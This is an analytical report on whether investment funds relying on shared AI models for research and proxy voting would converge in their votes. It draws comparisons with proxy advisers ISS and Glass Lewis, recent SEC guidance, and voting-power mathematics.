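None of these studies measured the effect of private data, but *Fin-Bias* (2026) tested the effect of shared data by asking models to rate investments with and without human analysts' ratings. Without the ratings, commercial models agreed with the analysts about 85–90% of the time. With them, many models averaged above 90%, and agreement rose sharply among open models that had agreed less before. Private research should reduce agreement, provided it contains information that the public documents do not. A small fund that turned to a chatbot because it could not afford analysts may have little research of its own to add.

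Studies conflict on whether fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, makes models more alike. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, trained models on examples of preferred answers and had them trade on forecasts. This training raised the correlation between the models' errors by 0.24 to 0.46 compared with untuned models. Ten of the trained agents, with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.70, were equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty were equivalent to hardly more. As a market, the ten were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone. Hossain and colleagues used a different training method on three small models and found that correlation fell slightly, by 0.02, after a short run on about 200 examples.

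Neither experiment is much like a fund that trains a model on years of its own research. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built specially for scoring work still shared many errors with general ones, including those from other vendors. If investing resembles grading, a fund that buys a specialised model may do little to make its decisions differ from other funds'. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that if two traders' systems encode market conditions in similar ways, their forecasts can differ only so much, even when each system has learned its own rule for turning that information into a forecast. The systems could look different in calm markets and converge under stress.

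Mixing models has the clearest measured benefit, though a limited one. Begin and colleagues cut ρ from 0.68 to 0.40 by using different models, which raises the effective number among ten agents from 1.4 to 2.2. Hossain and colleagues doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, by adding five small open models to six leading ones. But the mixed group's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own. A fund has little reason to accept worse advice to make the market as a whole more varied.

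Mandates, the rules on what a fund may hold and how it must vote, can overrule a model, as can a human reviewer. Nobody in this literature has measured their effect on ρ, but a simple example gives a sense of scale. Suppose the shared model is equally likely to favour either side, and each fund follows it half the time and otherwise decides independently at even odds. The correlation between any two funds is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the forty funds count as 3.7 independent ones. In a typical vote, about 20 funds follow the model and roughly half of the others agree with it by chance, so about 30 of the forty still vote its way.

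A set of models has no fixed ρ, because rewording the same news can change which of them trade at all.

Meng and Chen come closest to an estimate from real funds. Using quarterly filings from 10,957 American institutions between 2013 and 2024, they infer a ρ of about 0.60 from how little returns differ among the institutions they class as AI users. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, and institutions can also earn similar returns because they own the same large companies. Meng and Chen also define ρ differently. In the formulas above it is the correlation between two users' errors, while in their equations it is the weight on the noise that all AI users share. If shared and individual noise are equally large, the correlation is the square of that weight, 0.36. Any number of such funds would then be equivalent to at most 2.8 independent ones, instead of the 1.7 that a correlation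 of 0.60 implies.

Their data show little sign of the convergence under stress that Qiu and Han describe. AI users' returns were about as spread out in periods of stress as in calm ones, though quarterly figures could miss an episode that lasted days. Chen, Sialm and Xu's study of hedge funds suggests much less similarity overall. The two studies define AI users differently, and both rely on returns, which reflect everything a fund owns. Neither study had the records needed to estimate ρ directly, which would match the answers funds received from their models with the votes or orders that followed, for the same company at the same time.

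## Proxy advisers: how one supplier already moves many funds' votes

No one can yet match funds' votes to the answers they get from AI models, but researchers can often make a similar comparison for proxy advisers, by observing or working out both what an adviser recommended and how its clients voted. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. Lux, Choe and Terry (2026), in *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors*, report that ISS has over 3,000 clients and Glass Lewis about 1,300, and that common estimates put their combined share of the American market above 90%.

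### How a recommendation becomes a vote

An adviser starts with a benchmark policy, a published set of guidelines for every company it covers. Before a company's shareholder meeting, the adviser's analysts apply the policy to each item on the ballot, write a report and recommend how to vote.

The adviser may also run the software through which its clients vote. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) describes Glass Lewis's software, which fills in each fund's ballot with the recommended votes. If nobody at the fund intervenes, the software submits the ballot on a date the fund has set, usually four days before the meeting. To vote differently, someone at the fund has to open the ballot and change it. Funds can also switch off automatic submission. ISS STOXX, the group that includes ISS, advertises a similar system, with watchlists and tags that point a client's staff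 to the most critical meetings.

A client that disagrees with the benchmark can pay for a custom policy. According to Glass Lewis' *Custom Policy for Proxy Voting*, the client supplies its own voting guidelines, and the adviser's analysts set them up in software that applies them to the adviser's data. The ballot then arrives with the client's preferred votes already filled in. Advisers also sell ready-made policies for investors such as public pension funds or Catholic institutions. Clients with neither kind of policy follow the benchmark by default, so the adviser can change all their default votes at once by rewriting the benchmark, as ISS did for environmental proposals in 2025.

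Critics call it robo-voting when an investor lets an adviser's recommendations go through almost unchanged. Lux and colleagues report that the law professor Paul Rose found 114 institutions, with $5 trillion under management, that voted with either ISS or Glass Lewis at least 99.5% of the time in 2020. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because about 95% of ballot items are routine and nearly everyone votes the same way on them. But even if all of an institution's departures were on the contested 5%, it could have voted against its adviser on no more than about a tenth of those items. The 114 were not a single bloc, since some matched ISS and others Glass Lewis. Rose's report, *Proxy Advisors and Market Power*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the SEC considered disabling pre-filled votes in 2019.

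### How many votes the advice moves

In *Seven Questions about Proxy Advisors*, Larcker and Tayan (2024) conclude that recommendations influence votes but that nobody has established by how much. In one study of 713 institutions, cited by Lux and colleagues, institutions voted 95.3% of their shares for executive-pay plans that ISS supported, against 67.6% for plans that it opposed. This gap doesn't establish how much ISS influenced the votes, because ISS and shareholders could independently object to the same bad plans.

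Malenko and Shen (2016) separated the two in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*. In 2010 and 2011, ISS compared each company's total shareholder return (the change in its share price plus dividends) with the median for its industry, over one year and over three. It examined the company's pay in depth only if both returns were below the median. Companies just below this cutoff were much like those just above it, and they couldn't easily choose their side because the cutoff depended on their competitors' share prices on a particular day. But the companies just below it were more likely to get a negative recommendation.

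In the researchers' graphs, negative recommendations were about 20 percentage points more common just below the cutoff, and support for pay plans was about 5 points lower. If the recommendations caused the whole difference in support, each negative recommendation reduced support by 5 / 0.20 = 25 points. A formal estimate using companies closer to the cutoff showed a smaller jump in negative recommendations, from 10% to 25%, but again an effect of about 25 points per recommendation. So a negative ISS recommendation moved roughly a quarter of the votes, more than the 20% of the company that the forty funds in the example own together.

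Malenko and Shen checked whether investors were using the same cutoff themselves. When ISS dropped the rule in 2012, the difference in support disappeared. In 2010 and 2011, there was also no difference at the cutoff in votes on directors, although the same investors were voting at the same companies. The main weakness is that the sample has only 403 votes close to the cutoff, so the cutoff predicts ISS's recommendations too weakly for the usual statistical tests to be reliable. Wider samples don't have this problem and give similar estimates, but all the samples cover only pay votes, and funds may do more of their own research on other questions.

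The effect was 41 points at companies where institutional ownership was widely spread and 21 points where it was concentrated. The forty funds, which hold half a percent each, are the kind of shareholder that seems to rely on advice most. The largest managers depart from it more often. Lux and colleagues cite a BlackRock co-founder's figures showing that ISS backed over 70% of shareholder proposals in the 2016 and 2017 seasons, while four of the largest managers supported between 14% and 33%. She had an interest in showing her firm's independence.

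Moving a quarter of the votes rarely changed the result. Shareholders rejected only 29 of the 256 pay plans that ISS opposed. These votes are not binding, but most boards change their pay policies once 20–30% of votes go against them, so an adviser can affect what companies do even when it doesn't change the result.

Malenko and Shen's estimate of ISS's causal effect was also almost the same as the raw gap in their data. If many funds had reached ISS's conclusions through their own research, the raw gap should have been larger than that effect. Independent agreement therefore explains little of the gap, either because few funds voted on their own research or because their research had little in common with ISS's.

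Lux and colleagues point to a comparison with individual investors, most of whom don't see ISS's advice. When ISS opposed management, support for management was 50.7 points lower among institutions, but only 1.8 points lower among individuals. This is weaker evidence than the cutoff, because individuals may also want different things from a company or know less about it.

### How far funds shape the advice

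Clients also influence advisers. Hu and colleagues cite Shu's *The proxy advisory industry* as evidence that advisers cater to investors' preferences. ISS has argued that votes match its recommendations because its policies rest on principles many investors share. The cutoff study can't settle this because it measures the effect of a recommendation under an existing policy, which may itself reflect what clients wanted.

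Custom policies are the clearest way for clients to shape the advice they receive. Hu and colleagues obtained Glass Lewis's records for 25,046 funds and more than 31,000 American shareholder meetings between 2011 and 2017. About 80% of the funds had a custom or ready-made policy. ISS says custom policies covered about 86% of the shares it processed in 2022.

The researchers couldn't see the funds' voting policies, so they inferred them from ballots that the software had apparently submitted automatically. Among funds using the benchmark policy, 95% of these ballots matched the benchmark on every item. Among funds with their own policies, 74.5% matched it on every item, and only 59% did at meetings with an environmental or social proposal. One different vote makes the whole ballot count as different, so a smaller share of individual votes differed.

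Funds also intervened by submitting 36% of all ballots by hand, and they did so more often at contentious meetings. The rate was about 6 percentage points higher when Glass Lewis opposed management, and at least 13 points higher for special meetings, which companies call outside the annual schedule.

These figures undermine the idea that thousands of funds automatically cast the same vote, but they are compatible with Malenko and Shen's estimate. Funds with custom policies still see the benchmark recommendation, and some custom policies change only a few of the benchmark's rules. If a fund's policy keeps the benchmark's rules on pay, a benchmark recommendation against a pay proposal still becomes the fund's default vote.

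Even a fund with a detailed custom policy depends on the adviser's facts. Suppose many client funds vote against directors who sit on too many boards, but set different limits. If the adviser overcounts a director's seats, these funds may all vote against that director by mistake.

Pass-through voting, which lets a fund's investors decide how their shares are voted, can still result in votes that follow the same advisers' policies. Large managers offer small investors a menu of policies, and Brav, Li and colleagues' *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (2026) notes that proxy advisers designed many of them. They calculated that sixteen close votes in 2024 and 2025 would have had a different result if Vanguard had extended its programme to all its index-fund assets. Part of this effect comes from breaking up Vanguard's large block of votes. Still, investors who choose from a menu may pay little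 attention afterwards. In Hu and colleagues' data, funds with ready-made policies rarely submitted more than 5–7% of their ballots by hand, even for contentious meetings.

### How buying advice can crowd out research

A proxy adviser makes voting better informed only if its information is precise enough, according to a mathematical model in *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019). Shareholders in the model can research a proposal themselves, buy the adviser's recommendation, or both. Some observers expect the market to deal with bad advice because institutions are sophisticated customers who can ignore it or buy none, but in the model shareholders rely too much on poor information and do too little research. When the adviser's information is very good, they may use it too little, because the adviser makes more money by restricting how many buy it. A 2016 draft by Malenko and Malenko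 adds that an adviser can make decisions worse even if it knows more than the shareholders and nobody has a conflict of interest.

The forty funds can illustrate why. As before, each fund is right 60% of the time on its own, and an outright majority of them votes correctly about 87% of the time. Twelve funds then start following an adviser that is right 80% of the time. Each of the twelve is now right more often, but when the adviser is wrong, all twelve vote wrong together. At least 21 of the other 28 funds would then have to be right to outvote them, which happens only about 7% of the time. The group's accuracy falls to about 81%.

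If twenty funds buy the advice, the other twenty can no longer outvote them, so they have little reason to pay for their own research. The whole group would gain if more funds did research, but each fund pays the full cost of its own and shares the benefit with every other shareholder. A fund is therefore likely to buy the advice instead.

Hu and colleagues think custom advice makes this less of a problem, because different clients get different recommendations and can spend the time they save on the votes that matter. Funds with custom policies did react more to contentious meetings. When Glass Lewis opposed management, their rate of voting by hand rose 5 points more than other funds' did. This may be due more to the funds than to their policies, since funds that care most about voting are also the most likely to pay for a custom policy.

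### What carries over to AI models

A chatbot that recommends votes could displace funds' own research much as a proxy adviser does, especially at small funds. A fund can give a chatbot a standing prompt, just as it can give an adviser a custom policy, but in both cases funds with different instructions can still receive the same factual mistake. Checking a chatbot's recommendation may help less than checking an adviser's. A fund that doubts ISS can study the company's documents itself, but if it checks a chatbot's recommendation by having the same AI model read those documents, the check isn't independent.

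Companies know much more about how advisers decide. ISS published its cutoff, which also allowed Malenko and Shen to study it. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2013) found that a significant number of companies changed their pay plans before the vote to suit the advisers' known preferences, and that share prices fell slightly in response. In *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement*, however, Dey, Starkweather and White found that companies near the level of support that triggers an ISS review began talking to their shareholders more, which shareholders appeared to value.

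Companies can also contest advice in public. Lux and colleagues describe the case of AtriCure, a medical device maker that proposed limiting its officers' legal liability in 2024. ISS recommended voting for the proposal and Glass Lewis recommended voting against it, and AtriCure filed a rebuttal of Glass Lewis's reasoning.

If a foundation model tends to favour management or oppose high pay, that tendency is probably a by-product of its training. No published policy describes it, and the developer may not know about it. A company could ask the model about its own ballot but wouldn't know which version the funds use or what instructions they have given it. Boards are therefore less likely to change their plans in advance to suit a model, and less able to get its mistakes corrected.

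Advisers sell voting advice as their main product, so they have a reason to learn what clients want, but also a reason to slant their advice. ISS, for example, sells consulting to some of the companies it judges. In *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice*, Malenko, Malenko and Spatt argue that an adviser can earn more from its research reports by biasing the recommendations that go with them. A developer of general-purpose models earns little from any one vote, so it has less commercial reason either to slant its models' answers or to check them.

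Someone at the fund also has to enter a chatbot's answer on the ballot before it becomes a vote. The chatbot's answers would be as strong a default as a proxy adviser's recommendations only if the fund connected it to the voting software and let its answers fill in the ballot.

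## AI systems in shareholder voting

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using proxy advisers for votes at American companies and replaced them with Proxy IQ, an AI platform it had built in-house. Wells Fargo's wealth management arm dropped the proxy adviser ISS three weeks later. Both decisions followed an executive order against the advisers, and in December 2026 the SEC told managers of passive funds that they don't have to vote at all. If more managers stop using ISS and Glass Lewis, their votes might become more varied, or they might follow a few AI models.

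### What the banks replaced

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 accuses ISS and Glass Lewis of using their power to promote political agendas. According to a speech by the SEC official Brian Daly, published on CLS Blue Sky Blog, the order asks the SEC's chairman to consider whether proxy advisers should have to register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. It also asks the chairman to consider whether managers who follow the advisers' social and political recommendations breach their duty to clients, and whether funds that use the same adviser count as one group of shareholders. *A Turning Point For Proxy Advisors* (Adams, 2026) adds that the Secretary of Labor may classify the advisers as fiduciaries, which would legally require them to act in the interest of the pension plans they advise.

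All of these measures concern firms that sell voting advice. A general-purpose chatbot would probably fall outside most of them, so the order may push funds toward suppliers that regulators watch less closely.

Accounts differ on how much Proxy IQ decides. According to a company memo described in ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, the platform gathers and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, so JPMorgan no longer needs outside data or recommendations. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also gives recommendations to portfolio managers and handles the voting. A client note from the law firm Paul Weiss, *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Severs Ties With ISS and Glass Lewis*, says that AI tools make the decisions. But the memo, quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management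 Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, calls Proxy IQ a tool that "aggregates and analyzes proprietary data". Portfolio managers therefore probably still decide, though they may rarely reject a recommendation.

Before JPMorgan broke with the advisers in 2026, it had already planned to remove outside recommendations from its voting systems by the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive. If it kept to that plan, the 2026 break mainly ended its use of the advisers' data and research.

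Wells Fargo's new system seems to rely more on written rules than on AI. ESG Today's *Wells Fargo Launches In-House Voting System to Cut Reliance on Proxy Advisors* reports that the bank votes according to its own custom policy. The bank wanted to "take more direct responsibility" for its votes, according to *Proxy Advisors* (2026). Broadridge, a financial technology company, hosts the platform and processes the votes, according to Banking Dive. Other funds could use the same platform and still vote differently, because Wells Fargo sets its own policy. The system covers only client accounts for which the bank both chooses the investments and holds the vote. Romanek's *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors* notes that it doesn't cover the Wells Fargo mutual funds, for which another firm, Allspring, manages the investments and casts the votes.

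The advisers are also giving their clients less uniform advice. Braswell and colleagues report that ISS generally supported shareholder proposals on climate, diversity, human rights and political spending until 2026, when it began to judge them case by case. Glass Lewis plans to stop publishing policy guidelines in 2027 and, according to ESG Today, will no longer give clients a single recommendation on each vote. Funds will therefore have fewer ready-made policies to give to an AI model.

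### What the SEC told fund managers

Daly also recommended AI in his speech, describing an agent that could read hundreds of companies' proxy statements, compare them with the manager's own values and recommend votes at almost no cost. He added that managers would need to train such agents and review their output. He also questioned whether clients are well served by a manager whose votes on non-routine matters nearly match a proxy adviser's standard policy, but he did not discuss whether managers who used the same AI agent would have the same problem. Their different values would presumably lead them to vote differently, but only to the extent that each manager's instructions, rather than the shared model, determine the recommendations.

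The SEC's December 2026 *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* gives managers more ways to avoid deciding how to vote. It is aimed mainly at passive strategies, a category that includes both index funds and quantitative funds (which pick shares by formula). A manager and its client can agree that the manager will not vote, will always abstain, or will vote only on certain matters. The manager has to disclose the arrangement fully, and the client has to give informed consent. Quantitative funds that trade on similar models could therefore form a trading bloc without casting any votes.

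The guidance affects BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, among other firms, according to Bloomberg's *SEC urges BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street to advise clients on proxy votes* (2026). If these three managers stopped voting some of their shares, the remaining votes would carry more weight, including those of any bloc of small funds. A few meetings might also lack a quorum, the minimum turnout that state law requires for them to go ahead. The SEC cites an estimate that this would happen at about 3% of meetings if index funds did not take part. Funds can avoid this by abstaining, because abstentions count towards the quorum.

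Managers can instead let their funds' investors decide how to vote, and more of them are doing so. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 507,000 investors with $151.3 billion were in Vanguard's programme at the end of July 2026, up from 82,000 investors with $9 billion a year earlier. Weighted by assets, 38% of their choices went to a policy of voting with the company's board, 28% to the funds' own policy, and only 1% to mirror voting. Many of these investors will therefore vote alike because they picked the same policy from a menu, whether or not any of them asked an AI model.

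SEC chairman Paul Atkins urged managers to rely less on any single source of voting advice the day after the agency published the guidance, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). He was talking about proxy advisers, but his advice would also apply to a shared AI model.

### How closely a model follows a written policy

Daly's idea can keep votes varied only if a model follows the policy it is given. Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, tested this with ISS's policy. They gave Llama, a language model from Meta, proposals that shareholders had put to American companies between 2009 and 2021. They included the sponsor's argument for each proposal and the board's argument against it, and asked the model to answer "for" or "against". Its answers matched ISS's recommendations 71.7% of the time, and 75% when the researchers added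 ISS's published guideline for that type of proposal.

The written policy raised the model's agreement with ISS by only about three percentage points. The model may have learned ISS's views in training, since ISS publishes its guidelines every year, or the same arguments may lead it to the same conclusions. Agreement was highest where the guideline was most prescriptive and lowest where ISS decides case by case, since a vaguer policy leaves more of the decision to the model. Nearly 45% of ISS's guidelines on shareholder proposals were case-by-case in 2021, up from less than 15% in earlier years, and the share has probably grown since ISS changed its approach in 2026.

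Even the 75% is less impressive than it sounds. According to figures Lux and colleagues cite, ISS backed over 70% of shareholder proposals in the 2016 and 2017 seasons. A program that always answered "for" would have matched ISS in those seasons about as often as Llama did without the guideline over the whole period.

But Llama's disagreements with ISS don't look random. Among proposals with the same ISS recommendation, those the model favoured won more support from shareholders, including mutual funds that often depart from ISS's advice and so presumably do their own research. When the model backed an environmental or social proposal, the company tended to have more environmental and social incidents in the following year, while ISS's recommendations did not predict these incidents. This is encouraging for a single fund that wants good advice, but it also means that the model's departures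 from ISS are consistent enough to move all the funds that use it in the same direction.

Lee and Souther also found that ISS more often sided with management, against the model's reading of ISS's guidelines, when the company had disclosed hiring a governance consultant. They take this as a sign that companies may influence ISS but stress that it isn't proof, because such companies may also be lobbying in other ways.

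These results cover votes on shareholder proposals, which may become rare. Submissions fell from 951 in 2025 to 789 in 2026, according to Broadridge figures that Almazora reports. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) explains that in September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule that lets shareholders put proposals on the ballot. Lee and Souther left out contested board elections, where a bloc could have more influence.

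### Which way AI systems lean

Estin and colleagues studied contested elections. Their firm, Kekst CNC, advises clients in these contests, so it benefits if companies believe AI has changed how to win them. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity how to vote in contests from 2023 to 2025. Each system could support management's candidates, those of the activist (the investor campaigning for change) or some of each.

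On average, the four systems supported management in 37% of the contests. ISS supported management in 56% and Glass Lewis in 55%, though these two figures may cover a slightly different set of contests. Management won 59% of the time. Gemini supported management least, at 23%, and Perplexity most, at 41%. If the 37% is a simple average, ChatGPT and Claude must both have supported management about 40% or 41% of the time, so three of the four systems supported it at almost the same rate.

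Knowing how often two AI systems support management isn't enough to tell how closely their votes are correlated. If each supports management 41% of the time and they vote independently, they will agree in 0.41² + 0.59² = 52% of contests. If they reason in the same way, they could agree in all of them.

A tendency to favor activists affects the vote even if the funds' votes are not correlated. ISS supported activists in 44% of contests and the AI systems did so in 63%, counting mixed recommendations as support. The forty funds in the example together hold 20% of the company, so they would give the activist an average of 8.8% of the company's votes at ISS's rate and 12.6% at the AI systems' rate. Correlation would also make the forty funds shift their votes together from one contest to the next.

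Individual systems also changed their recommendation in 38% of the contests. In the other 62%, forty funds that asked the same system would mostly have received the same answer. Even where a system's recommendation changed, the funds would not necessarily split evenly. If four out of five answers favoured one side, 32 of the forty funds would still receive that recommendation.

The main weakness of the study is that the contests were already over. The systems could find out who had won and what ISS and Glass Lewis had recommended, and well over half of their responses gave the advisers' recommendations as a deciding factor. A fund that replaced ISS with a chatbot might therefore still be following ISS indirectly. The systems might answer quite differently in a live contest, before the advisers had published their recommendations. They also used many of the same other sources. Press releases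 made up nearly a third of all the sources they cited, which gives both sides in a contest a reason to write for AI systems.

*The AI Proxy Advisor* (Bakker, Couvert and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Hong Kong University and elsewhere, tests a system that combines three standard machine-learning methods to predict how a company's share price will react to a vote. The prediction covers the three days around the vote and allows for movements in the wider market. For each proposal, the system predicts the return if it passes and the return if it fails, then recommends the outcome with the higher predicted return. It is not a language model and doesn't weigh the arguments for or against a proposal.

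The researchers used only close votes. Investors have usually priced in an expected result before the meeting, so a lopsided vote reveals little about what the proposal is worth. The differences between proposals that barely pass and those that barely fail are also mostly due to chance, which makes the comparison fairer. In the final test, which used votes held back from 2020 to 2024, returns were about 1 percentage point higher when the result matched the system's recommendation than when it didn't. The result matched the system's recommendation in 53% of cases. Glass Lewis's recommendation matched the system's in 50% and ISS's in only 28%, although the researchers had to infer both advisers' recommendations from funds' voting records.

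By this standard, shareholders supported management's proposals too often, while ISS and Glass Lewis were too favourable to shareholders' proposals. The system opposed environmental and social proposals more often than the advisers did. This tendency comes from the system's goal, and a fund that cares about pollution for its own sake would want a different system. The researchers present their recommendations as a benchmark, not as a guide to how everyone should vote.

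The advantage might also shrink if many funds used the same system. Vote results would become easier to predict, so share prices would react less to the votes, and the system would have less to learn from.

### Will votes scatter or converge?

Rourke Reed (2026), in *JPMorgan's Split With Proxy Advisers*, expects voting results to become more varied if other managers follow JPMorgan, because each firm's own methods would replace the proxy advisers' benchmark. Estin and colleagues expect voting to become less varied among small and midsize funds, because many of them would come to share a few chatbots. They also think large managers' in-house systems will probably run on the major foundation models, so these managers' votes could vary less than the number of systems suggests.

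These predictions are compatible because they concern different funds. The largest managers already departed from the advisers' recommendations more often than other managers did, so if they stopped using the advisers, few votes that used to match would diverge. Small funds relied on the advisers more, and Rourke Reed warns that moving the work in-house could strain their budgets.

Small funds wouldn't necessarily vote more alike if they switched from proxy advisers to AI. According to Banking Dive, ISS had 48% of the proxy advice market and Glass Lewis had 42% in 2021, measured by the assets on which they advised. The Herfindahl index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen customers share a supplier, was therefore about 0.48² + 0.42² = 0.41. If the same funds used AI models in the proportions that Menlo Ventures reports for businesses, the index would fall to 0.28. If they used consumer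 chatbots in the proportions that StatCounter reports, it would rise to 0.66. These three figures are only a rough guide because they measure market share in different ways. The index also doesn't account for errors that rival models have in common.

It also leaves out custom policies. Most of the funds in Hu and colleagues' data had a policy other than the benchmark, and they would keep some of that variety if they gave the policy to their chatbot, but lose it if they just asked the chatbot how to vote. Small funds therefore seem more likely to converge than to scatter their votes, but no one has shown that this would produce more agreement than ISS already does.

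### Telling a shared policy from a shared model

Suppose two funds both have a rule against directors who sit on more than four boards. Both will vote against a director who sits on five, whichever model they use, and even if a person counts the seats instead. Now suppose neither fund has a rule for contested elections, and both ask Claude which side has the better plan. Here they agree because they use the same model, and they might disagree if one of them switched to Gemini.

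None of the three experiments separates the two causes. Lee and Souther changed the policy but kept the same model. Estin and colleagues compared four AI systems but didn't give them different voting policies. Bakker and colleagues built one system with one goal. To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary both at once, by having several models from different companies each apply several conflicting policies to the same ballots. They could then measure how often pairs of simulated funds agree, as in this table of invented figures:

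| What the two funds share | Agreement on contested items |
|---|---|
| Neither policy nor model | 60% |
| The model only | 70% |
| The policy only | 80% |
| Both | 90% |

In this example, sharing a model raises agreement by 10 percentage points and sharing a policy raises it by 20. Funds that share both agree 30 points more often than funds that share neither, which is the sum of the two effects. If funds that share both agreed 98% of the time, the model would also be leading them to interpret the same policy in the same way. This is most likely with vague policies, such as the case-by-case guidelines on which Llama matched ISS least.

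To measure how often AI models agree on votes, researchers would need to use meetings that haven't yet taken place and get the models' answers before ISS and Glass Lewis publish their recommendations. Otherwise the models could just repeat what they had read. The researchers could then add the advisers' recommendations and ask again, to see how much of the agreement comes from that shared source. They would also have to repeat each query, because a model can give different answers to the same question. It would help to have human analysts apply the same policies, since some agreement comes from the facts of the case and would occur without AI. The researchers should also leave out routine items.

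Real votes could provide a second test. Records from ISS may be more useful for this than JPMorgan's votes before and after January 2026, which make a poor comparison if the bank had already stopped using outside recommendations in 2024. The SEC sued ISS in 2026, and in November a court ordered the firm to hand over its voting data and the identity of the client behind each vote, according to Bloomberg. The SEC could use these records to identify funds that used to follow ISS and check whether those that left began to vote more alike. It would still have to ask the funds which AI models they had used.

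## How much voting power correlated small holdings have

Funds that follow the same model can agree on every ballot, but their agreement matters only if together they have enough votes to change the result. Whether they do depends as much on the other shareholders as on the funds.

### The forty funds in a board election

Suppose each of the forty funds casts 0.5% of the votes in a board election, 20% in all, and is equally likely to back the rival candidates or the board's. On average, the funds give the rivals 10% of all votes cast. The standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points if the funds decide independently, 7.2 points if the correlation between any two funds' votes (ρ) is 0.5, and 10 points if the funds always vote alike (ρ = 1), because the rivals then get either the full 20% or nothing from them.

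Now suppose the other shareholders give the rivals 36% of all votes and the board 44%. If the forty funds split evenly, the rivals lose with 46%. If all forty back the rivals, they win with 56%. The rivals need at least 29 of the funds to win. They would get that many about 0.3% of the time if the funds decided independently, and 50% of the time if the funds always voted alike. If each fund follows the shared model half the time and otherwise decides at random, ρ is only 0.25, but the rivals win about 36% of the time.

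Dividing the same shares among more funds doesn't weaken a bloc whose members are swayed by a common belief. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (Kirsch and Langner, 2012) compares such voters with independent ones. The expected margin between the two sides grows with the square root of the number of independent voters, but in direct proportion to the number who share a belief. By the paper's formulas, forty independent funds that together hold 20% of a company's votes would typically split by about five funds, or 2.5% of the company's votes. If 400 independent funds held the same 20%, the typical margin would be only 0.8%. If the funds shared a belief that was equally likely to have any strength in either direction, the margin would be about 10% with either 40 or 400 funds.

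### The chance of being decisive

A shareholder's voting power can differ greatly from its share of the votes. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) gives the example of four voters with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three have a majority, so those three are equally powerful, and the fourth voter can never affect the result.

The usual measure of voting power is the probability that a voter's choice decides the outcome. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a similar one in 1965. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) sets out the measure's two assumptions, that votes are independent and that each voter is equally likely to choose either side. If 200 funds each held 0.5% of a company's votes and voted under these assumptions, a single fund would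 be decisive about 6% of the time. If forty of them always voted together, that bloc would be decisive more than 99% of the time, because the other 160 would rarely split by a margin of 40 or more.

Gelman and colleagues reject these assumptions for real elections, which are much less close than coin flips would make them. A more realistic calculation starts from how much the other votes vary. Suppose the other shareholders' support for the rivals averages 40 points out of 80, with a standard deviation of 10. The bloc is decisive whenever that support is between 30 and 50 points, which happens about 68% of the time if support is normally distributed. If the other shareholders are evenly divided on average, with the same standard deviation, a single fund is decisive only about 2% of the time, because their support must fall within a particular half-point range.

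The 68% depends heavily on the assumed spread. It rises to 95% if the standard deviation is 5 points and falls to 38% if it is 20. If one fund departs from the model while the other 39 follow it, that fund moves only 0.5% of the votes, so the power lies with whatever determines the shared answer rather than with any of the funds.

Another measure, by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, gives a much lower figure. Shapley and John Milnor later applied it to a few large holders in an "ocean" of tiny ones. There, a lone large holder with a share w of the votes has power w/(1−w), which is 25% for a holder with 20%. The figure is also 25% if the other shareholders' support is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80 percentage points, since the large holder's votes decide the outcome in 20 of those 80 points.

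*An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) compared Banzhaf's measure of voting power with Shapley and Shubik's, using the shareholdings of 444 British companies in the mid-1980s. Leech judged the measures against expert opinion on who controls a company, including a long-standing view that about 20% of the votes is often enough for control. At Sun Life, the largest shareholder had 22% of the shares and the next largest had 3.5%. Banzhaf's measure gave the largest shareholder at least 98% of the voting power, while Shapley and Shubik's gave it 28%. Leech concluded that Banzhaf's measure fitted the evidence better, though that evidence was largely rules of thumb.

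A large shareholder can have much less power when there is a second one. At Liberty, two shareholders had almost 23% each, and the larger one had only 20–23% of the power by Banzhaf's measure. Among the 85 companies whose largest shareholder had 20–30%, that shareholder's median share of the power was between 37% and 46%, depending on what Leech assumed about the small holdings he couldn't see. The forty funds would therefore often fall well short of control, even if they always voted together.

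### Turnout and controlling owners

Low turnout gives more weight to those who vote. About 71% of individual shareholders and 9% of institutions don't vote their shares, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026). If the same rates apply to shares, and individuals own 30% of a company, about 72% of its shares are voted. Forty funds that together owned 20% of the shares and voted them all would then cast about 28% of the votes. If they voted only 77% of their shares, the average Brav and Li found for institutions, they would cast about 21% of the votes, close to their 20% stake.

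This advantage could shrink, because individuals are voting more. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reports that they voted 2 billion more shares in the 2026 season than in the previous one.

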